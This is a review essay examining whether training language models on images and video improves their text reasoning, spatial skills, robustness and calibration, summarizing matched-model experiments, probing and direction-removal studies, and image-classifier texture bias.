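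*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) presents the H-Test, in which a model sees up to 50 example sentences sorted into two groups and has to assign a new one. The rule might be that sentences in one group contain a capitalized letter, end in punctuation or repeat a word. People got every item right. Most language models scored around 50%, which is chance, and neither more examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped. Lee and Lim took this as a sign that models without senses miss how language looks and sounds. However, GPT-4o scored 75.0% and Claude 3 Opus 76.2%. Both can take images, but Lee and Lim tried several explanations for the higher scores and could not confirm any of them.

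The H-Test is weak evidence about the effects of missing observations, because nearly everything needed to find its rules, apart from rhyme, is in the text itself. For example, a program can check whether a sentence repeats a word without any visual input. The models more likely had trouble working out which feature mattered, a problem made worse by receiving tokens instead of individual letters.

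*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all in words. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, the text-only model Llama 3.1 405B scored 86% and a comparison group of graduate students scored 88%. On visual questions, the model scored 55% and the students 85%. The touch questions cover weight, so OPT-175B's earlier failure on mass was probably not due to a permanent limit of learning from text.

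The models had less trouble with colour than with space. They did worst on questions that required imagining a change, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, or where someone's elbows are when their hands are behind their back. These failures may not come from missing facts, since a model can describe a 7 correctly and still fail to work out what turning it would do. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini further on these written questions, its accuracy on rotated and divided symbols rose from 37% to 65%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the type of question, and similar training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models. Still, GPT-4o mini's improvement suggests that the right kind of text can partly fix the problem.

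Newer models similarly struggle to work out from a description what someone would see. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment using a standard test in which people arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue, and colour-blind people make characteristic mistakes. The researchers told leading vision-language models which type of colour blindness a viewer had and which cone cells were missing, and asked for the order that viewer would choose. For red-blind viewers, the models got as few as 2 of 20 layouts right, usually giving the order typical of green-blind viewers instead. When the researchers altered the colours to match what each type of viewer sees, the models scored 54 to 59 out of 60. With the altered colours, the models no longer had to work out from facts about the eye how the caps would look, which was the step they had failed.

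Text is therefore a good source for the typical properties of things, how they compare in ways people talk about, and which things belong together. It is a poor source for exact positions and shapes, small differences in appearance that people don't mention, and probably what actions involve for the body. The first link in the argument for observation holds for this second group. But answering the car wash question requires none of that information, because the answer depends on what things are for, which text conveys well.

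## How adding images and video to training changes performance on text

Developers who add images to a language model's training usually change other things at the same time. The images come with captions, so the new model trains on text that the old one didn't. Developers also tune the new model differently, and they use computation on images that they could have used on more text. If the new model does better or worse on written questions, any of these changes could be the reason. A matched comparison avoids this problem by using two models whose training differs only in the images or video.

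### Comparing ready-made models

Training a large model twice is expensive, so many researchers instead compare a vision-language model with the language model it started from. Yang and colleagues tested 30 models in 2025, including six such pairs. They compared four of the pairs on PerceptualQA, their set of written questions about the senses. The vision-language model scored higher in all four, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, with an average gain of 2.32. These gains were small compared with the 17-point gap between people, who scored 86.00%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.04%.

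Even the 2.32 points may be due as much to tuning as to images. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the four vision-language models, scored 51.00%. Yang and colleagues compared it with Qwen2-7B, which scored 49.36% but had not undergone instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and good responses. The instruction-tuned text-only model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scored 47.82%. The gain from images is therefore 1.6 or 3.2 points, depending on which text-only model is used for comparison. Among Alibaba's commercial models, the text-only Qwen-Max beat the image-capable Qwen-VL-Max by 4 points, though we don't know how closely the two are related.

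The second half of the benchmark, SensoryVec, tests the models' vectors for words. It has 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and a model passes a set if its vector for the first word is closer to the synonym than to the opposite. Guessing would give 50%. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest, at 72.21%, while its image-trained relative VisualBERT scored 64.18%. In the newer pairs of models, the two scores were within a point of each other. Many errors followed spelling. For example, "unwrinkled" came out closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth". This is a side effect of learning from text, and training on images evidently did not remove it.

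All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Finding a text-only model for a fair comparison is just as hard with newer vision-language models.

### Twin models with pictures and with padding

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports a much cleaner comparison. The team trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes. Both models in a pair read the same 250 billion tokens of web pages, books and papers, and the same 75 billion tokens of web documents with images. One model received each picture as a series of vectors. The other received a single meaningless vector, repeated to fill the same space, because deleting the pictures would have shortened the documents and changed the amount of training. The captions, the order of the data and the training settings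 were identical.

Wu, Wu and colleagues had already run a less controlled experiment, reported in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026). They kept the 250 billion text tokens fixed and added up to 75 billion tokens of image documents. General text scores held up, and spatial reasoning in text improved. But the added documents also contained text, so the improvement could have come from the extra text rather than the images.

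In the July experiments, a model trained with images needed more computation to predict plain text as well as a text-only model. It needed 4.7% more when the image documents had a tenth as many tokens as the plain text, and 16.9% more when they had three tenths as many. Comparing the twins doesn't reveal this difference, because the padded model uses just as much computation on its blanks as the other uses on images.

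To compare the twins, Wu and colleagues used the relative difference in loss:

gap = (loss with padding − loss with pictures) / loss with pictures

A positive gap means the pictures helped. On plain text, the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the largest gap would be a difference of less than 0.003. So training on the pictures made practically no difference to how well models of any size predicted ordinary text.

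The result was very different for text that accompanies pictures, where the gap grew from 3.35% at the smallest training budget to 8.09% at the largest. It rose roughly with computation to the power of 0.256, which means that ten times the computation makes it about 1.8 times as large. The models could see the picture when they predicted this text, and a caption that mentions a red bus is easier to predict when the bus is visible. The growing gap therefore shows that larger models make better use of a picture they can see, but it provides little evidence about what they know without it.

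Wu and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of model on text alone. In the largest pair, the model trained with pictures averaged 46.33% across 15 tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, logic and programming, and the model trained with padding averaged 45.75%. The picture model scored 4.3 points higher on questions about social situations and 4.2 points lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its score on those reasoning tasks had dropped by nearly 3 points in the last stretch of training, so differences of this size may well be noise.

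### Spatial questions asked in words

The pictures seem to have helped with spatial reasoning. The researchers measured this with another 15 text-only tests, sorted into six groups. In the localization tests, the model reads a description of a scene and has to identify which object is where, or how many there are. In the navigation tests, it is given directions or a maze drawn in text characters. In the planning test, Blocksworld, it has to find the moves that would stack separate blocks into a given tower. In the largest pair of models, the one trained with pictures averaged 44.25% at the end of training, and the one trained with padding averaged 39.87%.

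This table shows that pair's final scores, in percent, and the average gain, in points, over the 13 stages of training at which the researchers tested it.

| Task group | With pictures | With padding | Final gain | Average gain during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 27.6 | 21.0 | +6.6 | +5.2 |
| Localization | 40.0 | 33.5 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| Navigation | 44.6 | 42.0 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | +4.1 | +0.6 |
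| Spatial relations | 44.0 | 41.2 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Physical commonsense | 61.2 | 57.5 | +3.7 | −0.3 |

The final overall gain of 4.4 points probably overstates the effect, since the average over the 13 stages was only 1.9. Scores at individual stages are also unstable. In Blocksworld, the padded model jumped from 5.9% to 21.0% between the last two stages. The smaller pairs gained between zero and 3.6 points overall, the gains did not grow steadily with model size, and Wu and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, the gains in planning, localization and navigation persisted through most of training, which is hard to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from pictures and then use it on tasks without pictures.

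The result for physical commonsense matters more for the claim about reliability. Each question describes an everyday goal and offers two ways to achieve it, which may differ in the object, the material or how something is held up. Answering requires something close to the knowledge that observation is supposed to supply. Yet the model trained with pictures scored lower than its twin at 8 of the 13 stages. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can answer such questions from its training text, and both models were trained on the same text.

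The largest twins also made different kinds of mistakes in Blocksworld, over 1,964 attempts each. The padded model produced 1,121 plans in which every move was allowed but the tower was wrong or incomplete, compared with 523 for the model with pictures. But the model with pictures attempted an impossible move in 882 plans, compared with 427 for its twin, often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Some of this is because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong. Even so, one would not expect it from a model that had learned from pictures how blocks behave. The pictures seem to have helped the model to keep track of the target arrangement, but not to avoid physically impossible moves.

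Wu and colleagues also read the explanations that all 12 models gave for eight of the problems. Of the 27 correct answers, 9 relied on reasoning with a substantial error. In one case, the largest model with pictures moved right where the instructions were to move down, but still named the correct destination. A gain in accuracy on tests like these can include answers that the model would get wrong if the question changed slightly.

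### Captions, video and unfamiliar text

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on video and recordings of movement through real places, as well as captioned images. LeCun, who has argued strongly for learning from the world, is a senior author. Unlike the twins, these models learned to predict images as well as text. The main comparison was between a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion visual or mixed tokens.

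Tong and colleagues measured performance on text by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 13 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They measured perplexity on web text from the same source as the training data and on Notes, an in-house collection that resembled the training data less. The Notes results are directly relevant to distribution shift.

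Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on the familiar web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. On Notes, every mixture, including the one with video, did slightly worse than text alone. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that multimodal training may involve "a minor trade-off in text generalization". The effect is small and was measured on a single collection, and perplexity does not measure whether a model answers questions correctly. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if visual data made a model's use of language more robust.

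The researchers blame much of the damage on captions, which are written differently from ordinary web text. They estimated how much several sets of captions differed from the training text. The synthetic captions differed most and were associated with some of the worst perplexity, especially on Notes. The video had no captions, which fits its advantage on familiar text, but captions can't be the whole explanation because the model trained on video still did slightly worse on Notes.

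A separate series of models gave a more favourable result. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, a multimodal model's perplexity was about 2% lower than a text-only model's on familiar web text (13.3 compared with 13.6) and 0.4% lower on Notes, which was unfamiliar (23.7 compared with 23.8). The effect of visual data on text is so small that its direction depends on the model's design. With a different architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts of the network, the multimodal model did slightly worse on web text, at 12.3 compared with 12.0.

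Adding text made the models better at generating images, but adding images hardly changed their performance on text. Ordinary video also helped with visual tasks. A model trained on robot navigation recordings and ordinary video planned routes better than one trained on twice as many recordings. So the lack of improvement on text does not mean that the models learned nothing from the video.

Images of documents have had a clearer effect on text scores. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on scientific papers, either as page images or as text that software had extracted from the pages. They then tuned both versions the same way. Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions after training on page images and 76.2% after training on extracted text, although the test contained no images.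 The three other models they tried also did better with page images. Extraction garbles equations, tables and diagrams, which page images keep intact.

But an image of a page from a physics paper is a record of a person's testimony, not of the events the paper describes. These results are a reason to be careful with the word "visual", because training on images can improve a model's answers to text questions even when the model has observed nothing outside a document.

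### Raw video and the loss of mathematical skill

Most developers start from a finished language model, so it is useful to know what video does to one. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, took Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-only model, and trained it on nearly 7 million clips from YouTube, with no captions or other text. This is called mid-training because it comes between the original training and the final tuning. An encoder turned the frames into 64.4 billion visual tokens, and the model learned to predict each one from those before it. The loss was the average of

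1 − cos(predicted vector, actual next vector)

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers then gave this model, and a copy that had skipped the video, the same instruction tuning on 3.9 million images with accompanying text.

Training on video raised the average score by 5.1 points on ten image tests and by 2.9 points on four video tests. Nearly all of the gain appeared in the first 30% of the video training. Some of the largest improvements were on charts and scanned documents, which YouTube clips teach little about, so the model may mainly have become better at reading the encoder's vectors. Hwang and colleagues say they would need to shuffle the frames to find out whether the model learned anything from their order. They also sampled only one frame every five seconds, so a cup that fell off a table would usually land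 before the next frame.

The model trained with video averaged 48.9% on 14 text tests, and the one trained without it averaged 48.0%. Most of this difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The video model scored 5.5 points higher on the reasoning tasks, but instruction-tuning runs from the same starting point differed by as much as 11.7 points on them, so that lead could easily be chance. Video made almost no difference on PIQA, a written test of common sense about everyday physical tasks, where the scores were 72.2% with video and 72.3% without.

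The two models had both lost ground to the original Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 51.4%. The damage was mostly to mathematics and reasoning:

| Test | Original model | Image tuning only | Video, then image tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 45.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
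| PIQA, physical common sense | 71.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |

The model lost 23.5 points on school mathematics, a serious drop, probably because it had no text-only problems to practice on during instruction tuning, rather than because of the images themselves. Every tuning example included an image. The model kept its knowledge and common sense but became worse at multi-step reasoning. Hwang and colleagues suggest that video reduced the loss because the model had already adapted to visual tokens and needed to change less during tuning.

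Adding text back into the training mixture helps limit these losses. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, notes that several groups had found such losses. When the researchers made 17% of their tuning examples text-only, the model lost less of its performance on Basque text, and it also got better at answering questions in Basque about images. A similar precaution makes sense when training a language model on robot movements, but it only protects skills the model already had.

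To measure how images affect a vision-language model's performance on text, we have to compare models trained on the same text. Otherwise, a finished model may do worse than its parent because of a poor tuning mixture, or better because its developers included good text examples.

### Did anyone measure robustness?

Several experiments varied pictures or video of the world while keeping the text the same. Tong and colleagues measured prediction on an unfamiliar collection of text, which is a limited test of distribution shift, and the others measured accuracy on standard tests. None measured whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, or whether it resists attacks. Two other studies measured calibration and consistency under rewording directly, but neither isolates the effect of observing the world.

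Two tests of factual recall come closest to measuring the twins' factual errors. At the end of training, the largest model with pictures scored 57.9% on TriviaQA and its padded twin scored 56.7%. On NaturalQuestions, which uses questions that people typed into a search engine, they scored 23.6% and 23.7%, and the padded twin was ahead at 11 of the 13 stages. These results show no sign that pictures reduce factual mistakes. But recall tests don't distinguish a false answer from an admission of ignorance, so they only roughly measure how often a model states falsehoods.

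*Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could still answer questions after they were reworded. They trained the model on questions and answers about invented authors, then asked the questions in different words. They scored each answer by how much of the reference answer it contained. Training on text alone gave 42.3%. Also presenting each question as synthetic speech and as a picture of the printed words raised this to 57.5%. Training on paraphrases instead gave 54.6%, and combining paraphrases with speech and pictures gave 73.9%.

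Their explanation is that each training example changes the model in two ways. Part of the change strengthens the fact itself, which helps however someone asks for it. The rest strengthens the link between the answer and superficial cues, such as the exact wording. In a simplified mathematical model, they estimate the share of the training gain that carries over to a reworded question as

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

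Here ρ is the fraction of the cues in the original wording that remain after the rewording, and Π measures how hard it is to fit all the training versions through superficial cues alone. If half of the cues remain, different versions share no cues, and the cues are as strong as the fact itself, then Π equals the number of versions. In that case, 75% of the gain carries over with one version and 87.5% with three.

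The extra kinds of input did make the model more robust. But the speech and pictures contained exactly the same information as the text. The model became more consistent because it was trained on each fact in several forms, with no new observation of the world. The same could happen in ordinary multimodal training, where a picture and its caption have much the same content. So even if a future matched experiment finds that images make answers more stable, it will need a control like this one to show that what the images depict is responsible.

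The evidence on calibration is less encouraging. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, compared LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model behind it, on multiple-choice questions without images. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

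If a model is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0.30. Vicuna answered 53.9% of the questions correctly and had an error of 0.20. LLaVA answered 39.8% correctly and had an error of 0.42, so it was less accurate and much more overconfident. Two other ways of estimating confidence gave smaller errors for both models, but LLaVA's were still larger than Vicuna's.

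Both models are from 2023, and LLaVA had different tuning as well as images, so it's unclear whether the images caused the damage, as with the loss of mathematical skill. The damage isn't universal, since Yang and colleagues found that a later version of LLaVA scored slightly higher on questions about the senses than the Vicuna model it was built on.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the form of the input directly affected LLaVA. The model answered 88.3% of their questions about photographs correctly. When they replaced each photograph with a written description, accuracy fell to 72.3% and the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. When they replaced the description with a new picture generated from it, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and the error fell to 0.15. The new picture could show details of the original photograph that the description had left out only by chance,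 so LLaVA did better with it mainly because it was a picture. For this model at least, training on images had left it less able to use information given in words.

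## Whether a model uses what it learned from images when it reads text

A model may learn something from pictures but not use it when it reads a question without a picture. Comparing the twins trained with pictures and with padding suggests that some transfer happens, since pictures improved several spatial skills tested in words. But those models saw images from the start of training. Most vision-language models begin as finished language models to which developers add an image encoder, and they may behave differently.

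In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about a picture but treats pure text as a language-only model would. In a strongly multimodal model, visual training also changes how the model represents text, so it does better on written tasks that are easier to solve by picturing them. The claim that observation makes language models reliable depends on the models being strongly multimodal, because people ask chat assistants many questions without attaching a picture.

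### Counting shapes from drawing code

To tell the two kinds apart, Singh and colleagues built a task with two equivalent versions. Each item is a short Python program that draws rectangles and trapeziums one straight line at a time, with the lines in random order. The model receives either the program or the picture it draws, and has to count the shapes of each kind. One program draws these eight lines, with coordinates rounded here to whole numbers:

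| Line | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (109, 159) | (118, 216) |
| 2 | (60, 154) | (109, 159) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (79, 2) |
| 4 | (79, 2) | (78, 54) |
| 5 | (118, 216) | (40, 208) |
| 6 | (40, 208) | (60, 154) |
| 7 | (78, 54) | (0, 52) |
| 8 | (0, 52) | (1, 0) |

Lines 3, 4, 7 and 8 join end to end into one closed shape, and lines 1, 2, 5 and 6 form another. Both shapes have four sides, so the model also has to work out their angles. Before rounding, line 3 runs 77.98 across and 1.54 down, while line 4 runs 1.03 back and 51.99 down. Two lines meet at a right angle if the products of these distances add up to zero, and here

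77.98 × (−1.03) + 1.54 × 51.99 ≈ −0.3

which is practically zero for lines of this length. Opposite sides are also equal, so this shape is a rectangle. The other shape has parallel sides of 50 and 79, which makes it a trapezium. The right answer is one of each, as anyone who saw the picture would know at a glance.

The main comparison was between two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, and the text-only models they were built on, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo. A model scored a point only if it got both counts right. The vision-language models did well when given the picture but far worse when given the code, where they did about as badly as the text-only models. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not fix this, although they helped models count the total number of shapes, for which joining up the lines is enough. The models apparently had the most trouble with the angles.

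Singh and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal states as the models read the code. Some probes predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums. Others predicted which of 256 pictures matched the code, using vectors from an image encoder never trained on text. Both kinds did better than chance, and better than the same probes on a model with random parameters, so the states contained some visual structure. But the text-only models generally had as much of it as the vision-language models. The picture-matching result was similar for ordinary photographs and their captions.

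Further visual training doesn't reliably help with text either. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a selective training method that improved two models' use of images but hardly changed their scores on text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, LLaVA-1.5 13B's score rose from 45.9% to 46.0%. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), reinforcement learning on image tasks raised scores on two written tests of general knowledge but lowered them on two written tests of mathematics.

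### Teaching a model to imitate its own vision

Singh and colleagues did manage to teach a model some of the missing transfer. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher looked at the picture, while the student read only the code and learned to reproduce the teacher's internal states just before the answer. The loss was the average, over all layers, of

‖student's state − teacher's state‖²

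which is the squared distance between the two states after scaling each to length 1. Neither copy received a question or a count during this training. The training pictures contained at most four shapes, but the student also did better than the original model on programs that drew up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

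This shows that text training had not already taught the model everything it could learn about the task. It is weaker evidence that the student pictures anything. The teacher's states reflect which shapes it has just seen, so the student was indirectly learning to work out the shapes from the code. Training it on the correct counts might have worked as well, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that they tested the method on only one artificial task.

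### Removing a direction from a model's internal states

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They tested what vision-language models' reasoning depended on by interfering with the models during text tasks, rather than by comparing scores.

They began with the average internal vector for text, μ_text, and the average for images, μ_visual. The direction that separates the two is

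v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

where dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. During a text-only task, they replaced each internal state h with

h − α(h·v)v

Here h·v, the projection of h onto v, measures how far h extends in that direction, and α sets how much of the projection to remove. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, then h·v is 3 and the new state is (0, 4). The part of h at right angles to v stays the same. If this change makes the model worse at one kind of task but not at others, the model was probably using v for that kind of task.

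Zhang and colleagues got their main result from Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that converts images into tokens and processes them together with text tokens. In one task, called navigate, the model must judge whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Removing the direction at a single early layer lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of about a hundred random directions had a comparable effect. When they removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only relative, accuracy on navigate fell by only 2.0 points. They concluded that multimodal training had made the model depend on this direction for the task.

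I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

Chameleon-7B's score on navigate, a yes-or-no task where guessing scores about 50%, fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. A score that far below chance suggests that the removal changed how the model answered as well as how it reasoned, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts explain part of the change. The drop was smaller in two other runs, at 20.7 and 13.2 points. The comparison with LLaMA-7B is also weak. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so a direction that matters in one model may mean nothing in the other.

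The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, tested on written questions that require taking another viewpoint. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Removing the direction cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder one. The model still gave complete answers nearly every time, and removing random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model needs the direction to answer such questions.

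The direction isn't purely spatial, though. When the same model had to track objects' colours as someone repainted them, removing the direction lowered its accuracy from 100% to 79.3% with three repaintings and from 96.0% to 44.0% with twelve. The removal also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 100% to 29% when it only had to recall colours and materials from a description.

### Why dependence does not show a benefit

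Singh and colleagues tested whether visual training makes a model better at a written task, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether a trained model depends on a particular direction. Removing that direction harms a model that relies on it, but this doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had never been trained on images. Strengthening the direction hardly helped. The largest gain in Qwen3-VL-8B was 3.3 points on one spatial task, and Chameleon-7B got worse.

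The two studies agree fairly well on the Qwen2.5 family, which both tested. Zhang and colleagues took the direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the spatial task fell by 18.5 points relative to the control task, so the text-only model was already using something like this direction. Singh and colleagues similarly found that the text-only model's states contained about as much visual structure as those of the vision-language model. Qwen2.5 seems to have learned much of its spatial structure from text.

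Zhang and colleagues argue that visual training then amplifies and purifies this structure. The evidence is better for purifying than for amplifying. In the Qwen3 family, the relative drop was about 34 points in the text-only model and 30 in the vision-language model, so the dependence was no stronger after visual training. But the removal also lowered the text-only model's scores by about 5 points on every task, while the vision-language model's scores on control tasks were unaffected.

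Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the design of the models. Chameleon learned from text and images together, while Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral add an encoder to a finished language model. Learning to produce images may also matter. BAGEL both interprets and generates images, and uses a separate route for each. Removing the direction associated with generation lowered BAGEL's spatial accuracy by 16.8 points relative to the controls, but removing the one associated with interpretation had no such effect. This is only weak evidence, because removing the generation direction also lowered BAGEL's score on school mathematics by 53.6 points, and Qwen3-VL shows a strong effect even though it doesn't generate images.

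The tasks also differ. A model needs a rough running record of where it is to follow a few steps and turns, and text contains plenty of directions to learn from. The drawing code requires it to match up coordinates and estimate angles from them. A representation that is good enough for the first task may be too coarse for the second. Neither study ran the other's task on its own models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the design rather than the task.

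### Better use of what the text already says

Visual training can also change how a model handles text without teaching it anything about the visible world. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave models long lists of statements about which city each person lives in and which food each person likes, then asked where the person who likes a certain food lives. Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0% right and the text-only Qwen3-8B got 62.6%, although the task involved no images and required no outside knowledge.

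To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a similar puzzle. The model read a list of coloured shapes, then a list that linked each shape to an item, and had to name the item that went with a given colour. It was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. They then trained it further with pictures of the shapes in place of the first list, and finally with a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%, although it still never saw more than eight shapes at once during training.

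The original model had learned a shortcut that fails when a list is longer than any it has seen. It tracked red's position in the list, say second, and then retrieved the item linked to that position. In a picture, a shape can be anywhere, so the model had to link the colour to the shape itself, and it kept doing so when it went back to text. Buzeta and colleagues confirmed the change by copying internal states from one puzzle into another and checking whether the answer followed the position or the content.

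This gain under distribution shift is real, and it came from removing a spurious correlation, as advocates of visual training hope. But a picture of a red circle gave the model no information that the words "red circle" had not. Inserting meaningless tokens into the written lists, without pictures, raised accuracy to 57.5%, achieving nearly two thirds of that gain. Using both methods raised it to 83.6%. The pictures therefore helped by breaking up a regularity in the text, and other kinds of variety can have part of the same effect.

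*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement. The study compared seven vision-language models with the language models they were built on. Each model read a description of a scene and answered yes-or-no questions in which a general word, such as "animal", replaced a specific one, such as "dog". To get credit, the model also had to answer correctly when each of four unrelated words replaced the specific one instead. Six of the seven vision-language models did better than their text-only counterparts.

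When Qin and colleagues asked models direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models' vectors for the words were also organized in nearly the same way. Qin and colleagues concluded that visual training had improved how the models applied their knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. This is encouraging, because the car wash failures also seem to involve knowledge that models have but don't apply. However, the vision-language models had also practised answering questions about scenes. Qin and colleagues checked that the models had not memorized the answers, but the practice could still have helped, even without the images.

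### Confidence when there is no picture

Visual training may also make a model worse at judging its own answers. LLaVA was overconfident relative to Vicuna on text-only questions, and Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a newer pair of models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.4% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.034, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct answered 81.0% correctly with an error of 0.078. As with LLaVA, instruction tuning may have caused the difference rather than the images, since only the second model had undergone it.

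Kim and colleagues argue that a vision-language model is built for visual input and becomes unreliable without it. To fix this, they added the Latent Imagination Module, a small network that converts the question into vectors in the format LLaVA normally receives for an image. They left LLaVA unchanged and trained only the module, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions, to make the correct answers more probable.

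They compared it with two alternatives. The first had an image generator draw a picture that might help with each question. The second was temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. This makes an overconfident model less confident without changing its answers.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 53.9% | 0.201 |
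| LLaVA, text only | 39.8% | 0.420 |
| LLaVA with a generated picture | 40.1% | 0.395 |
| LLaVA with temperature scaling | 39.8% | 0.095 |
| LLaVA with the module | 62.2% | 0.037 |

The module also raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 66.0% on eight sets of questions that were not in its training, and reduced average calibration error from 0.384 to 0.125. Blank images and random vectors did not produce similar gains, so the improvement depends on what the module supplies.

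However, the module probably does not imagine anything. Its training included no pictures, and nothing required its output to resemble one. It also raised LLaVA's accuracy well above Vicuna's, a larger gain than one would expect from undoing the damage of a missing image. On science questions that normally come with a picture, LLaVA scored 56.8% with the module and no pictures, compared with 54.5% with the real pictures, even though the module had no information about what the missing pictures showed.

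A simpler explanation is that the module learned how to make LLaVA answer multiple-choice questions properly. Two of the largest gains on new questions were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical (from 32.5% to 68.0%) and whether two sentences mean the same (from 34.0% to 66.0%). In both sets, about two thirds of the items have the same answer, so LLaVA could have made these gains largely by switching from one habitual answer to the other. Training a similar module for Vicuna on the same 2,000 questions would help show whether the repair has anything to do with vision.

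## How robust models trained directly on images are

If direct observation made models robust, image classifiers should be robust. They learn from photographs instead of people's accounts of what they saw, so they already get the kind of training that language models are supposed to need. People do supply the labels, such as "tabby cat", but a label is a tiny part of each example.

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million web photographs in 1,000 categories. Most were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture and combine the results layer by layer. These networks became very accurate on new photographs from the same collection, but they also failed in ways that people do not.

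### Texture, backgrounds and tiny changes

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Elephant skin is a very good sign of an elephant in ordinary photographs, so a network can score well on ImageNet without learning much about the shape of elephants.

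The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained the same network on the results. It chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%, and coped better with almost every distortion they tried except blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets and then tuning on the originals raised it to 76.7%. The repainted pictures recorded the world less faithfully than the photographs, but they helped because they broke a spurious correlation, much as pictures of coloured shapes did in Buzeta and colleagues' puzzle.

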